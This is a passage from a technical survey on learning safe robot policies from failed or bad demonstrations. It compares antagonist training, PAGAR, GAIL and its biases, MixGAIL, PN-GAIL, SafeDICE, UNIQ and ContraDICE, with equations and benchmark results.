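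They then used data from a telepresence robot that had to approach one person without disturbing another. An expert provided 47 successful runs with the real robot. For safety, the team recorded 59 failures in a simulator by deliberately driving the robot into simulated people, following them or standing too close. Adding failures again improved the score for good behaviour but made little difference to the score for bad behaviour. Both scores used rewards that ordinary IRL had inferred from the recordings, and the team did not test the final policy on the robot, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have been safer around it.

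### An antagonist that tries to succeed

PAGAR, short for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward, also has a protagonist and an antagonist, but its antagonist does not try to fail the task. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to deal with reward ambiguity. Instead of committing to the single reward that fits the demonstrations best, they keep a set $\mathcal{R}$ of rewards under which the expert does well. For any reward $r$ in the set, the antagonist $\pi_A$ learns to get the highest possible return $U_r$. The difference between its return and the protagonist's is the protagonist's regret. PAGAR looks for the protagonist whose largest regret is as small as possible:

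$$\min_{\pi_P} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left[ \max_{\pi_A} U_r(\pi_A) - U_r(\pi_P) \right]$$

The algorithm alternates between training the two policies and searching for a reward under which the protagonist does much worse than the antagonist.

Suppose two rewards both fit an expert who passes a hole at a safe distance. Reward A counts only speed, while reward B also counts distance from the hole:

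| Protagonist's route | Return under A | Return under B | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the hole | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| At a safe distance | 8 | 9 | 2 |

Under reward B, the antagonist stays away from the hole and scores 9, which exposes the weakness of a protagonist that passes close to it. PAGAR therefore chooses the safer route. Recording this antagonist's route as a bad demonstration would be a serious mistake. A PAGAR antagonist might fail the real task under a misleading reward, but only by accident.

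An earlier version, *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023), gives a small example in which ordinary IRL fails. The agent must visit each of two states with probability at least 0.5. The best-fitting reward counted only one of them, and the policy trained on that reward reached the other state less than 25% of the time. With a wide enough set of rewards, PAGAR produced a policy that met both requirements.

The main experiment in the 2024 paper used two grid mazes in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it. Zhou and Li added PAGAR to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and to a variant called VAIL. With ten demonstrations, the PAGAR versions needed fewer steps in the environment than the originals to learn good policies. PAGAR also helped VAIL when there was only one demonstration. The PAGAR versions also did better when the agents had to learn in three differently arranged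 mazes using demonstrations from another maze.

The score in these mazes is zero unless the agent reaches the target, so the results show that PAGAR helps agents complete tasks. Testing whether it also makes them safer would require a separate count of accidents.

### What IRL and antagonist training each require

The methods differ in what they assume, what an engineer has to supply and what comes out:

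| Method | Main assumption | What it needs | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | The expert favours routes with a higher reward | Good demonstrations, features and a model of the environment | A reward |
| Constraint inference | The expert is nearly optimal under a known reward | Good demonstrations, the reward and a model or simulator | Prohibitions |
| IRL from failure | Failed runs differ from good ones in ways the features capture | Good and failed demonstrations, features and a model | A reward and a policy |
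| Antagonist training | The failure signal covers the dangers that matter | A failure signal and somewhere safe to fail | Bad demonstrations |

These requirements affect which dangers each method can find. Suppose an expert always steers a delivery robot around a patch of wet floor. If the simulator treats wet and dry floors alike, an antagonist will never discover the danger, but the expert's detour could reveal it. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) makes a similar case for IRL in environments where it is hard to define or simulate every catastrophe.

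By contrast, expert demonstrations would not reveal an open stairwell behind the robot's charging station, because the expert has no reason to go near it and so never detours around it. An antagonist rewarded for falling could find the stairwell in a simulator that includes it. Combining expert and antagonist demonstrations would cover both dangers, and IRL from failure already accepts both kinds.

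## Does generative adversarial imitation learning already supply negative examples?

IRL from failure needs someone to record failed runs, whereas generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) produces negative examples as a by-product of training. Its discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and an unskilled learner often hits walls. If those collisions could replace bad demonstrations, there would be little reason to train antagonists.

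### The training loop

In Ho and Ermon's formulation, the policy $\pi$ and the discriminator $D$ push the same expression in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D} \; \sum_{s,a} \Big( \rho_\pi(s,a) \log D(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a) \log(1 - D(s,a)) \Big) - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, and $D(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1. The discriminator increases the expression by outputting values near 1 for the learner's pairs and near 0 for the expert's, so $D$ estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and $\lambda$ sets its weight in the expression. Ho and Ermon omitted the entropy term in eight of their nine tasks.

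A high $D$ is therefore bad for the learner. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that some papers use the opposite convention, in which a high $D$ means that a pair looks like the expert's. Combining the discriminator from one convention with the reward formula from the other would train the learner to behave as little like the expert as possible.

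Each round of training has four steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy, and the algorithm records the state-action pairs it visits.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step that raises $D$ on these pairs and lowers it on the expert's.
3. The algorithm gives each pair a cost of $\log D(s,a)$ and adds to each action's cost the discounted costs of the steps that follow.
4. The policy takes a step towards actions with lower totals. Ho and Ermon used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far the policy can move at once.

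Minimising the cost $\log D$ is the same as maximising the reward $-\log D$. This reward is 0 when $D = 1$, about 0.69 when $D = 0.5$ and about 2.3 when $D = 0.1$.

GAIL can learn from very few demonstrations. Ho and Ermon trained it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using four recordings of about 50 state-action pairs each. GAIL matched the expert's score of about 3,570, while behavioural cloning (BC) scored about 50.

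### The best possible discriminator

Hold the policy fixed and suppose that $D$ can take any value at each pair independently. The discriminator can then maximise each pair's term in the sum separately. The derivative of that term with respect to $D$ is $\rho_\pi / D - \rho_E / (1 - D)$. Setting it to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)}$$

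If the learner visits a pair as often as the expert does, $D^* = 0.5$. If it visits three times as often, $D^* = 0.75$ and the reward falls to 0.29.

The maze expert always passes to the left of the hole, so $\rho_E = 0$ both on the right-hand route and for a step into the hole. If the learner tries both, $D^* = 1$ for each, so the harmless detour and the fatal step both give a reward of zero, however often the learner takes them. Unlike an antagonist's recordings, GAIL's negative examples therefore don't distinguish behaviour that leads to failure from behaviour that merely differs from the expert's.

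GAIL's negatives are also temporary, whereas an antagonist's recordings would stay in the dataset. Once the learner stops stepping into the hole, Ho and Ermon's algorithm has no new examples of doing so, and further training could change $D$ there. The formula becomes 0/0 for any state-action pair that neither the learner nor the expert visits, so any value of $D$ fits.

### Can GAIL still tell a crash from a detour?

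In practice, the discriminator is a neural network, so it cannot set $D$ separately for each state-action pair. It generalises from similar pairs, and similarity to the expert is sometimes a good guide to safety. If the state includes the distance to the nearest wall and the expert always keeps well away, the network could learn that being close to any wall is unlike the expert's behaviour.

But similarity to the expert can also be misleading. If the expert moves right with the action (0.08, 0) just above a wall, the fatal action (0.08, −0.03) is very close to a demonstrated one, while a safe route on the other side of the hole is far from anything the expert did. A smooth discriminator could easily give the crash a higher reward than the safe route.

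The long-run return separates crashes from detours better than the immediate reward does. Suppose the agent has 20 steps left and would earn about 0.69 on each by behaving like the expert. Without discounting, a crash that ends the run loses all 13.9 points, while a detour that replaces five of the steps loses only 3.5. GAIL can therefore learn to avoid crashes more strongly than detours, even though its discriminator gives both the same immediate reward.

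But this depends on the reward being positive. The reward $\log(1 - D)$ also favours expert-like behaviour but is always negative. With it, the same 20 steps earn −13.9, while a crash with $D = 0.99$ earns −4.6 and ends the run, so crashing is the better choice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias. Survival bias is a problem in the maze too, because reaching the target also ends the run, and an agent could keep collecting 0.69 per step by lingering in familiar places.

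*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a simple test for these biases. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the run. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always favours long runs will do well on the first version even if it has learned nothing from the demonstrations.

Orsini and colleagues found signs of the same effect in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of their ten tasks, a run ended early if the robot fell over or dropped a pen. The always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared once they corrected for the bias. Some of GAIL's apparent skill at staying upright may therefore come from a built-in bonus for survival rather than from imitating the expert.

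*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov et al., 2018) corrects this by adding an artificial state that the agent occupies after a run has ended. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. If the expert never falls, only the learner's falls lead to this state early, so it works much like a failure signal.

In the maze, the extra state would not distinguish success from failure, because Kostrikov and colleagues represent it by a marker set to one and zeros everywhere else, whether the agent has reached the target or hit a wall. Only the step into the wall would count against the learner. To separate the two endings, an engineer would have to mark which runs failed, so GAIL would need a failure signal, just as an antagonist does.

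### Close to the expert is not always safe

If GAIL succeeded completely, none of this would matter. Ho and Ermon prove that running IRL with an unrestricted cost function and then RL yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. GAIL's objective, without the entropy term, is also minimized by an exact match. An expert that never crashes has zero occupancy on every fatal state-action pair, so a learner that matches it perfectly never crashes either, even without a concept of danger.

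A near match gives much weaker protection. With the best discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which on Ho and Ermon's definition runs from 0 for identical behaviour to $2 \ln 2$ (about 1.39) for behaviour with no overlap. Suppose the expert always reaches the target on its twentieth step, and the learner does the same except that in one run out of five its last step goes into a wall. Fatal steps then make up only 1% of the learner's behaviour. Ignoring discounting, the divergence is about 0.0075, so a learner that crashes in 20% of its runs can be almost perfect by GAIL's own measure. The divergence would be the same if the last step in those runs were a harmless sidestep.

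Santara (2017), in *RAIL*, found that GAIL agents often had more very bad runs than the expert on several simulated control tasks, as measured by the expert's own cost function. Risk-Averse Imitation Learning (RAIL) adds a penalty on the average cost of the worst runs, and its agents had fewer of them. RAIL uses no bad demonstrations, so they are not the only remedy. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) likewise argues that risk-neutral imitation is not guaranteed to do as well as the expert on its worst runs.

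With limited data, an exact match to the expert is neither attainable nor desirable. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, a finite set of recordings leaves the expert's estimated occupancy at zero for most state-action pairs, so matching it exactly would forbid every pair the recordings missed. GAIL avoids this by relying on a network to generalise, which brings back the problem of similarity. The network can also memorise the recordings. Orsini and colleagues found that measures against this overfitting mattered mainly on their harder tasks.

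GAIL's training can also be unstable. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) used GAIL as a baseline on a set of robot manipulation tasks. It was the best method at placing an object on a shelf, but on all the other tasks its training was unstable and its final success rate was low.

### Learning about walls by hitting them

GAIL gets its negative examples from the learner's own actions, so the learner usually has to make a mistake, such as hitting a wall, before the discriminator has any data on it. Ho and Ermon ran 500 rounds of 50,000 steps on the Hopper task, 25 million steps in total, to imitate as few as 200 recorded state-action pairs. A simulated humanoid took 75 million steps. Santana warns that this much trial and error may be risky on physical systems.

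Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a behavioural clone to save time, but this may not make early training safer. Orsini and colleagues found that the clone usually got worse quickly, because the untrained discriminator gave it meaningless rewards, and the final gain was small in most tasks. RL algorithms that reuse old experience helped more. They needed far fewer steps than PPO, which learns mostly from its newest runs, but they still had to explore.

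Antagonists also crash, because they are trained to fail. If both methods run in the same simulator, neither puts anyone at risk, and the antagonist's only advantage is that its failures are labeled. The advantage is larger when the protagonist will learn on real hardware, or from recordings alone with an offline method such as SafeMIL, because the simulator can then supply failures that the protagonist never has to experience.

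### When successes become negative examples

GAIL's labels cause a different problem as the learner improves, because the discriminator still trains on the learner's successful runs as negatives. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) calls these runs false negatives.

With unlimited data, labeling the agent's successful runs as negatives would do little harm, since the expert's identical runs would balance them and the discriminator's output $D$ would settle at 0.5. With limited data, the discriminator can reduce its loss by learning irrelevant quirks of the expert's recordings. A successful run that lacks those quirks may then receive as little reward as a failed one.

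Żołna and colleagues tested this in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions and sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. Because success could depend on the whole run, their discriminator scored each complete run together with its instruction, and the agent received its reward only at the end. To measure the damage, they used the environment's true reward, which the agent never received, to remove successful learner runs from the negatives.

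They also tried a remedy that needs no true reward, which pairs each learner run with a randomly chosen wrong instruction before using it as a negative example. A run that reached the yellow key might serve as an example of failing to reach the red ball. They combined this with an extra discriminator that learned to tell finished expert runs from unfinished ones.

The full datasets contained 125,000 to 354,000 demonstrations, depending on the task. With all of them, BC passed the 99% success rate that counts as solving a task on all three tasks below, and GAIL did so on none. The table gives success rates in per cent with 1/64 and then 1/8 of the demonstrations:

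| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object by location | Put one object next to another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BC | 67.3 / 90.8 | 65.2 / 95.9 | 26.8 / 77.9 |
| GAIL | 52.3 / 86.6 | 60.4 / 90.4 | 26.9 / 80.8 |
| GAIL, successes removed from negatives | 99.5 / 99.5 | 98.2 / 99.5 | 66.7 / 93.1 |
| GAIL with wrong instructions and extra discriminator | 98.9 / 99.7 | 96.5 / 99.2 | 98.2 / 99.6 |

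Removing the successes made a large difference, although it did not solve the hardest task, reaching 97.4% even with the full dataset. Every remaining negative example is a failed run, which is close to what an antagonist would supply. The difference is good evidence that it matters what the negative examples represent, and that a failure signal can be valuable even if the agent never receives it as a reward.

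The experiment provides less evidence about safety, because it defined failure as not carrying out the instruction. Pairing runs with wrong instructions would not help much with collisions either, because those runs count as negatives whether the agent drove safely or crashed.

### Adding crashes to GAIL

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *MixGAIL*, gave GAIL actual crashes to learn from. Their method leaves the discriminator alone and adds a bonus to the learner's reward:

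$$r(s,a) = -\log D(s,a) + \eta\, \text{CoR}(s)$$

CoR, the "constraint reward", compares the state's distance from the expert's states, $d_E$, with its distance from the states in the bad demonstrations, $d_N$. The weight $\eta$ shrinks during training. In the simplest case, with the method's shape parameter set to 1, the bonus is

$$\text{CoR}(s) = \frac{1 + d_N}{2 + d_E + d_N}$$

A state at distance 1 from the expert's states and 3 from the crashes gets 0.67, and one with the distances reversed gets 0.33. A harmless detour can therefore get a higher reward than an approach to a wall, even if the discriminator scores them the same. The bonus also works from the start, because the recorded crashes may include situations the discriminator has not yet been trained on, such as a car reaching a corner at high speed.

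The distances are crude, though. Each is the root mean square distance to every state in the set, and the mean squared distance to a set of points equals the squared distance to their average plus their variance. The bonus therefore depends only on the average and spread of each set. In the maze, crashes spread evenly along all four outer borders have their average position in the middle, so the bonus would reveal little about where the borders are. (The same identity would remove a limitation that Lee and colleagues mention, that the cost of computing the bonus grows with the dataset.)

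MixGAIL was tested in TORCS, a racing simulator, and on a small radio-controlled car. In both tests, it received about as many state-action pairs in total as GAIL, but half of them came from bad demonstrations. Those demonstrations came from half-trained agents that crashed or skidded while trying to drive well, so no antagonist was involved.

In the simulator, MixGAIL took 2.65 million steps on average to reach 95% of the expert's score, about 28% fewer than GAIL's 3.66 million. On the real car, the score was the distance covered before a collision or the end of the track. MixGAIL finished at an average of 97% of the expert's score over four trials, and GAIL at 80%.

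Replacing half the good data with bad data therefore helped, which suggests the crashes contained information that more good driving did not. However, no version of MixGAIL used the distance bonus with good data alone, so the bonus may explain part of the gain. The speed comparison is also mainly of historical interest, because both methods used TRPO, which discards old experience, and Orsini and colleagues later showed how much reusing it can save.

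Lee and colleagues also tried training the discriminator on the bad demonstrations directly. That version took 2.78 million steps and scored lower, at 0.975 of the expert's score compared with 1.015. They attribute its instability to pairs that appear in both good and bad demonstrations, which give the discriminator conflicting training signals. An antagonist's harmless early steps could cause the same conflict.

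### Imperfect demonstrations are not failures

Other extensions of GAIL deal with demonstrations of mixed quality. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, weighted each demonstrated state-action pair by a confidence score $r$, the probability that it came from an optimal policy. People label some of the scores, and a classifier predicts the rest. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *PN-GAIL*, found that under this weighting a poor action that appears often enough can still receive a higher reward than a good one that appears rarely.

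PN-GAIL counts each pair partly as a positive example, with weight $r$, and partly as a negative one, with weight $1 - r$. If $p$ is the distribution of the demonstrations and $p_\theta$ that of the learner, the optimal discriminator becomes

$$D^* = \frac{(1 - r)\,p + p_\theta}{p + p_\theta}$$

Suppose the demonstrations contain a poor action with $r = 0.2$ five times as often as a good one with $r = 0.8$, and the learner currently tries both equally often. The optimal discriminators then give these rewards:

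| Method | Poor action | Good action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAIL | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Confidence weighting | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| PN-GAIL | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Only PN-GAIL prefers the good action. Liu and colleagues tested it on six simulated control tasks with confidence labels on 20% of the demonstrations, and it outscored GAIL, confidence weighting and two other methods on all six.

A low score in PN-GAIL means that a state-action pair is probably not optimal, so slow, safe driving could get one too. Even a certain failure gets no special penalty, because with $r = 0$ the formula gives $D^* = 1$ and a reward of zero, the same as for a harmless action that nobody demonstrated. Feeding an antagonist's recordings to PN-GAIL could teach the learner about a crash before it has one, but would not penalize the crash more than an unfamiliar detour. MixGAIL's bonus can roughly distinguish the two.

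Other methods don't need confidence labels. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) treats imperfect demonstrations as unlabelled instead of wholly good or bad. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the demonstrators' identities. It trains a classifier to predict who produced each pair, and alternates between estimating each demonstrator's skill and each pair's probability of being optimal. An expert has to answer only a few queries to identify which of the two groups of behaviour is the good one. The method performed almost as well as training on the optimal pairs alone, even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was optimal. But it sorts behaviour by quality rather than by danger.

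Most of these tests used demonstrations from trained agents. Orsini and colleagues found that such demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones when comparing imitation methods, so the methods' rankings may change with human data.

The main approaches to imitation get their negatives from different places, and only antagonist training starts from failure itself:

| Approach | Source of negatives | What a negative means | Interaction needed | Failure signal needed |
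| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BC | Other actions in the recorded states | The expert did not choose it there | None | No |
| IRL | Behaviour that the current reward predicts but the expert avoids | The expert passed it up | Usually, unless a model is available | No |
| GAIL | The learner's own runs | Unlike the expert | Many runs by the learner | No |
| Antagonist-generated data | Runs by agents trained to fail | Part of a run that leads to failure | Many runs by the antagonists | Yes, or a task reward that penalises failure |

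## How much do bad demonstrations improve safety in experiments?

The main experiments on learning from bad demonstrations used runs from careless or unskilled agents, not antagonists. Usually these agents had been trained to earn a high return with no penalty for danger. The results therefore measure how much a learner gains from bad demonstrations in general, but do not show whether an antagonist's demonstrations would help as much.

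### Learning from a fixed dataset

These experiments use offline imitation learning, in which the learner gets a fixed set of recordings and does not act in the environment during training. SafeMIL works this way too. The dataset usually has a small labelled part and a much larger part that is mixed and unsorted. As Jang, Kim and colleagues pointed out in *SafeDICE* (2023), labelled failures often accumulate without special effort, such as black-box data from crashed cars. The thousands of trips that end without a crash include both careful and reckless driving, and sorting them would take much more work.

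Researchers score a trained policy in a simulator by its return and its safety cost, which adds up violations such as entering a hazard zone or exceeding a speed limit. Most tasks also have a limit on this cost.

Behavioural cloning (BC) is the usual baseline, but its strength depends on which runs it copies. If it copies the whole mixture of safe and reckless driving, a method can beat it just by recognising some of the bad behaviour. BC trained only on the safe runs is much harder to beat, but it needs labels identifying those runs, and most offline methods that learn from bad demonstrations assume these labels are unavailable.

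### Subtracting the bad behaviour

SafeDICE starts from the fact that the unlabelled data is a mixture. Let $d^U$, $d^P$ and $d^N$ be the occupancy measures of the unlabelled data, the preferred behaviour and the bad (non-preferred) behaviour, each scaled to sum to one. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled behaviour is bad, then $d^U = (1-\alpha)d^P + \alpha d^N$. Rearranging this gives the preferred behaviour, and SafeDICE trains the policy to match it:

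$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(d^\pi \,\Big\|\, \frac{d^U - \alpha d^N}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that half of the unlabelled driving is bad, so $\alpha = 0.5$, and that there are only three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Unlabelled data | Bad runs | After subtracting half the bad runs | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
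| Pulling away from rest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Stopping at red lights | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Running red lights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Pulling away makes up most of every bad run, but it keeps its full share because the safe drivers do it just as often. Nobody has to work out which actions in a bad run were harmful.

In practice $\alpha$ is unknown. SafeDICE sets it to the smallest value of $d^U/d^N$, which is the largest $\alpha$ that leaves no entry negative. In the example, this ratio is 1 for pulling away and 0.5 for running red lights, so the method correctly sets $\alpha$ to 0.5. In general, the estimate is accurate if the bad drivers do something that safe drivers almost never do. The ratios are estimated with a classifier trained to tell the bad runs from the unlabelled ones. As in SafeMIL, the policy is trained by weighted BC on the unlabelled data.

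The subtraction also assumes that the labelled bad runs contain the different kinds of failure in the same proportions as the unlabelled data. An antagonist's recordings could easily violate this assumption. Suppose running red lights makes up 20% of the unlabelled behaviour and hitting kerbs 1%, while the antagonist's recordings are half one and half the other. Dividing each unlabelled share by the antagonist's share gives 0.4 and 0.02, so SafeDICE would set $\alpha$ to the smaller value, 0.02. It would remove all the kerb strikes, but running red lights would still make up 19.4% of the remaining behaviour.

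Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on this kind of mismatch in a small grid world, where the labelled and unlabelled bad runs combined two bad policies in different ratios. SafeDICE still avoided both policies, but an antagonist's recordings could be far more lopsided.

Their main experiments used five simulated tasks. The first three involve balancing a pole on a cart, walking on two legs and walking on four. In the other two, from a set of tasks called Safety Gym, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The bad runs came from agents trained without regard to the cost, and the safe runs from agents trained to keep it low. Each result below gives the return, as a percentage of a reference score, followed by the average cost:

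| Task | Bad runs / unlabelled runs | Clone of the mixture | SafeDICE | Cost of the safe runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole | 80 / 5,000 | 100.2 / 184.4 | 99.9 / 154.9 | 72.0 |
| Walker | 10 / 2,000 | 98.4 / 152.3 | 99.7 / 68.9 | 56.1 |
| Quadruped | 50 / 2,000 | 100.2 / 178.1 | 99.7 / 148.2 | 97.0 |
| Goal | 50 / 2,000 | 94.1 / 51.5 | 92.0 / 39.5 | 13.8 |
| Button | 50 / 2,000 | 88.6 / 98.2 | 71.5 / 70.7 | 12.1 |

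On all five tasks, SafeDICE's cost was between 16% and 55% lower than the clone's. It came close to the safe demonstrators only on the walker, where it closed 87% of the gap between them and the clone. On the other four tasks it closed between 26% and 37%. The safe demonstrators also had much lower returns than the reckless ones on the button task (8.3 against 21.9 before scaling), which makes SafeDICE's drop in return there less worrying.

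The walker results also show how much depends on the algorithm. Jang and colleagues gave the same ten bad runs to three other methods:

- One weighted BC by a classifier's estimate of how bad each action was. Its cost was 105.6.
- Another learned a reward by assuming that every unlabelled run was better than every bad one, which is false for the bad runs hidden in the mixture. Its cost was 128.5.
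- The simplest cloned the mixture while lowering the probability of the actions in the bad runs. Its cost was 173.2, which is worse than the 152.3 of a clone that had no bad labels at all.

The last method probably suffers from the labelling problem. It penalises every action in a bad run, including pulling away from rest.

SafeDICE got worse on the walker when Jang and colleagues removed the labelled bad runs, so the labels contributed. It also got worse when they dropped the requirement that some policy could produce the estimated occupancy measure.

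### Moving away from bad demonstrations

A more direct approach is to make the learner's behaviour as different as possible from the bad demonstrator's. Jang and colleagues considered doing this by maximising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi \| d^N)$, but rejected it as unstable because this divergence has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if the learner ever does something the bad demonstrator never does. For example, if the bad demonstrator never sounds its horn, a car could make the divergence infinite by sounding its horn once an hour while driving as recklessly as before.

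Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, found a more stable version of the idea. (The final version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 under the title *No Experts, No Problem*.) Their objective is

$$\min_\pi \min_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\mathrm{UN}}}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r(s,a)] - H(\pi) + \psi(r)$$

where $\rho^{\mathrm{UN}}$ is the occupancy measure of the undesirable behaviour, $\rho_\pi$ is the learner's and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The search over $r$ looks for a reward that is low on the bad demonstrations and high on the learner's behaviour, and the search over $\pi$ looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. The term $\psi(r)$ penalises extreme rewards, and with a suitable choice, such as a quadratic penalty, it keeps the distance finite. Unlike in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), both searches push the expression down, which makes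 the training cooperative.

A learner trained only to differ from a bad driver could still drive badly, for example by spinning on the spot. UNIQ therefore relies on the unlabelled mixture of runs in two ways. It estimates how much more common each state-action pair is in the bad runs than in the mixture, which lets it learn the reward from the larger dataset. It then obtains the policy by weighted BC on the mixture, giving more weight to actions with a high estimated value, so the learner chooses among actions that appear in the recorded runs. When Hoang and colleagues removed the unlabelled data and trained only on the bad runs, the results were inconsistent, so antagonist recordings alone would presumably not be enough for this method.

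They tested UNIQ on four Safety Gym tasks, using either a simple point robot or a harder-to-control car. For the results below, the mixture contained 400 safe runs and 1,600 unsafe ones. Each entry gives the return and then the cost:

| Task (cost limit) | Clone of the mixture | SafeDICE | UNIQ | Clone of the safe runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point-Goal (25) | 27.1 / 48.8 | 27.0 / 46.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 | 25.9 / 26.0 |
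| Car-Goal (25) | 34.1 / 52.0 | 33.5 / 50.5 | 27.9 / 31.0 | 26.2 / 23.6 |
| Point-Button (25) | 29.2 / 118.7 | 28.8 / 114.6 | 10.3 / 19.1 | 16.4 / 29.1 |
| Car-Button (50) | 21.0 / 191.4 | 21.4 / 198.1 | 5.1 / 65.8 | 4.4 / 56.7 |

UNIQ reduced the cost by 40% to 84% compared with the policy cloned from the mixture. SafeDICE hardly changed it, although it had reduced the cost by 23% and 28% on Jang and colleagues' versions of the goal and button tasks. The datasets were different, and four-fifths of the mixture used here was unsafe.

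The last column, for a policy trained only on the 400 safe runs, is the most informative. This policy had a lower cost than UNIQ on three of the four tasks. On Point-Button, UNIQ had the lower cost but also a much lower return. UNIQ's ratio of cost to return was no better than this policy's on any task. Labelling some of the bad runs therefore achieved about as much as sorting out all the safe ones would have. This is useful to someone who has accident reports and no time to review ordinary trips, but it doesn't show that bad demonstrations teach a learner something that good ones can't.

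Hoang and colleagues report a partial counterexample. They varied the number of labelled bad runs from 25 to 500 on the two goal tasks, and UNIQ reached a lower cost than the safe clone when it had enough of them. They attribute this to UNIQ actively avoiding bad behaviour. That may be right, but an agent can also lower its cost by doing less. On Point-Button, for instance, UNIQ's return of 10.3 was well below the safe demonstrators' average of 15.6.

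Results were much better on two tasks in which a simulated robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. On one of them, Cheetah, UNIQ reduced the cost to zero with a single labelled bad run and the same 400–1,600 mixture. Its return was 2,755, about the same as the safe demonstrators' 2,751. SafeDICE's cost was 576, not far below the bad runs' average of 622.

One run was probably enough because the violation is so simple. A speeding robot breaks the limit for most of the run, and its speed is part of the state, so one recording contains hundreds of examples of the only failure that counts. In the goal and button tasks, the layout changes with every run and the robot can go wrong in many places, so it matters much more that the demonstrations cover a wide range of situations.

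### Separating the data from the algorithm

Comparing UNIQ with SafeDICE reveals which algorithm makes better use of bad demonstrations, but it can't reveal how much the demonstrations themselves contribute. For that, someone has to run the same algorithm with and without them. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, did this with a method called ContraDICE, which learns from labelled good runs, labelled bad runs and an unlabelled mixture. Its objective is

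$$\min_{d^\pi} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi \| d^G) - \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi \| d^B)$$

where $d^G$ and $d^B$ are the occupancy measures of the good and bad behaviour. The weight $\alpha$ has a different meaning here than in SafeDICE. It sets how strongly the learner avoids the bad runs relative to matching the good ones.

Subtracting a divergence could make the objective hard to optimise, for the reason Jang and colleagues gave. Writing out both terms shows when it doesn't:

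$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{s,a} d^\pi \ln d^\pi - \sum_{s,a} d^\pi \left(\ln d^G - \alpha \ln d^B\right)$$

The second sum is linear in $d^\pi$, and the first is convex as long as $\alpha \le 1$, which means that matching the expert counts for at least as much as avoiding the bad behaviour. The objective then has no local minimum that is worse than the global one.

Suppose an expert goes left and right of an obstacle equally often, while the bad runs go left 80% of the time. If we ignore the environment's dynamics and set $\alpha = 0.5$, the best $d^\pi$ is proportional to $(d^G)^2/d^B$, which gives 20% left and 80% right. The learner therefore mostly avoids the left-hand route. This makes sense if going left caused the failures, but if the bad runs crashed later for some other reason, avoiding the left has no benefit. An antagonist that usually takes the same route before crashing could cause this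 problem.

The experiments covered 18 datasets involving simulated walking robots, robot hands and a robot in a kitchen. Each had one labelled expert run, ten labelled bad runs from low-quality data, and a mixture of that same low-quality data with a small number of expert runs. A score of 0 corresponds to acting at random and 100 to the benchmark's expert level:

| Method | Labelled runs it used | Average score |
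| --- | --- | --- |
| Clone of the one expert run | Good | 2.9 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| Clone of the mixture | None | 26.4 |
| ReCOIL, the best earlier method tested | Good | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE without the bad runs | Good | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |

Adding the ten bad runs to ContraDICE's training data, with the other data unchanged, gained 15.3 points. Switching from ReCOIL to ContraDICE without bad runs gained 22.2 points, so the better algorithm helped more than the bad demonstrations. If Hoang and colleagues had compared only the full method with ReCOIL, readers might have attributed the entire 37.5-point gain to learning from failure.

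The gain varied widely between datasets. On one dataset for moving an object with a robot hand, the bad runs raised the score from 34.5 to 92.1. On a dataset for opening a door, the score rose only from 104.7 to 105.0 because the learner was already at expert level. Some of the average gain may also come from tuning, since Hoang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each task, while the version without bad runs fixes it at zero.

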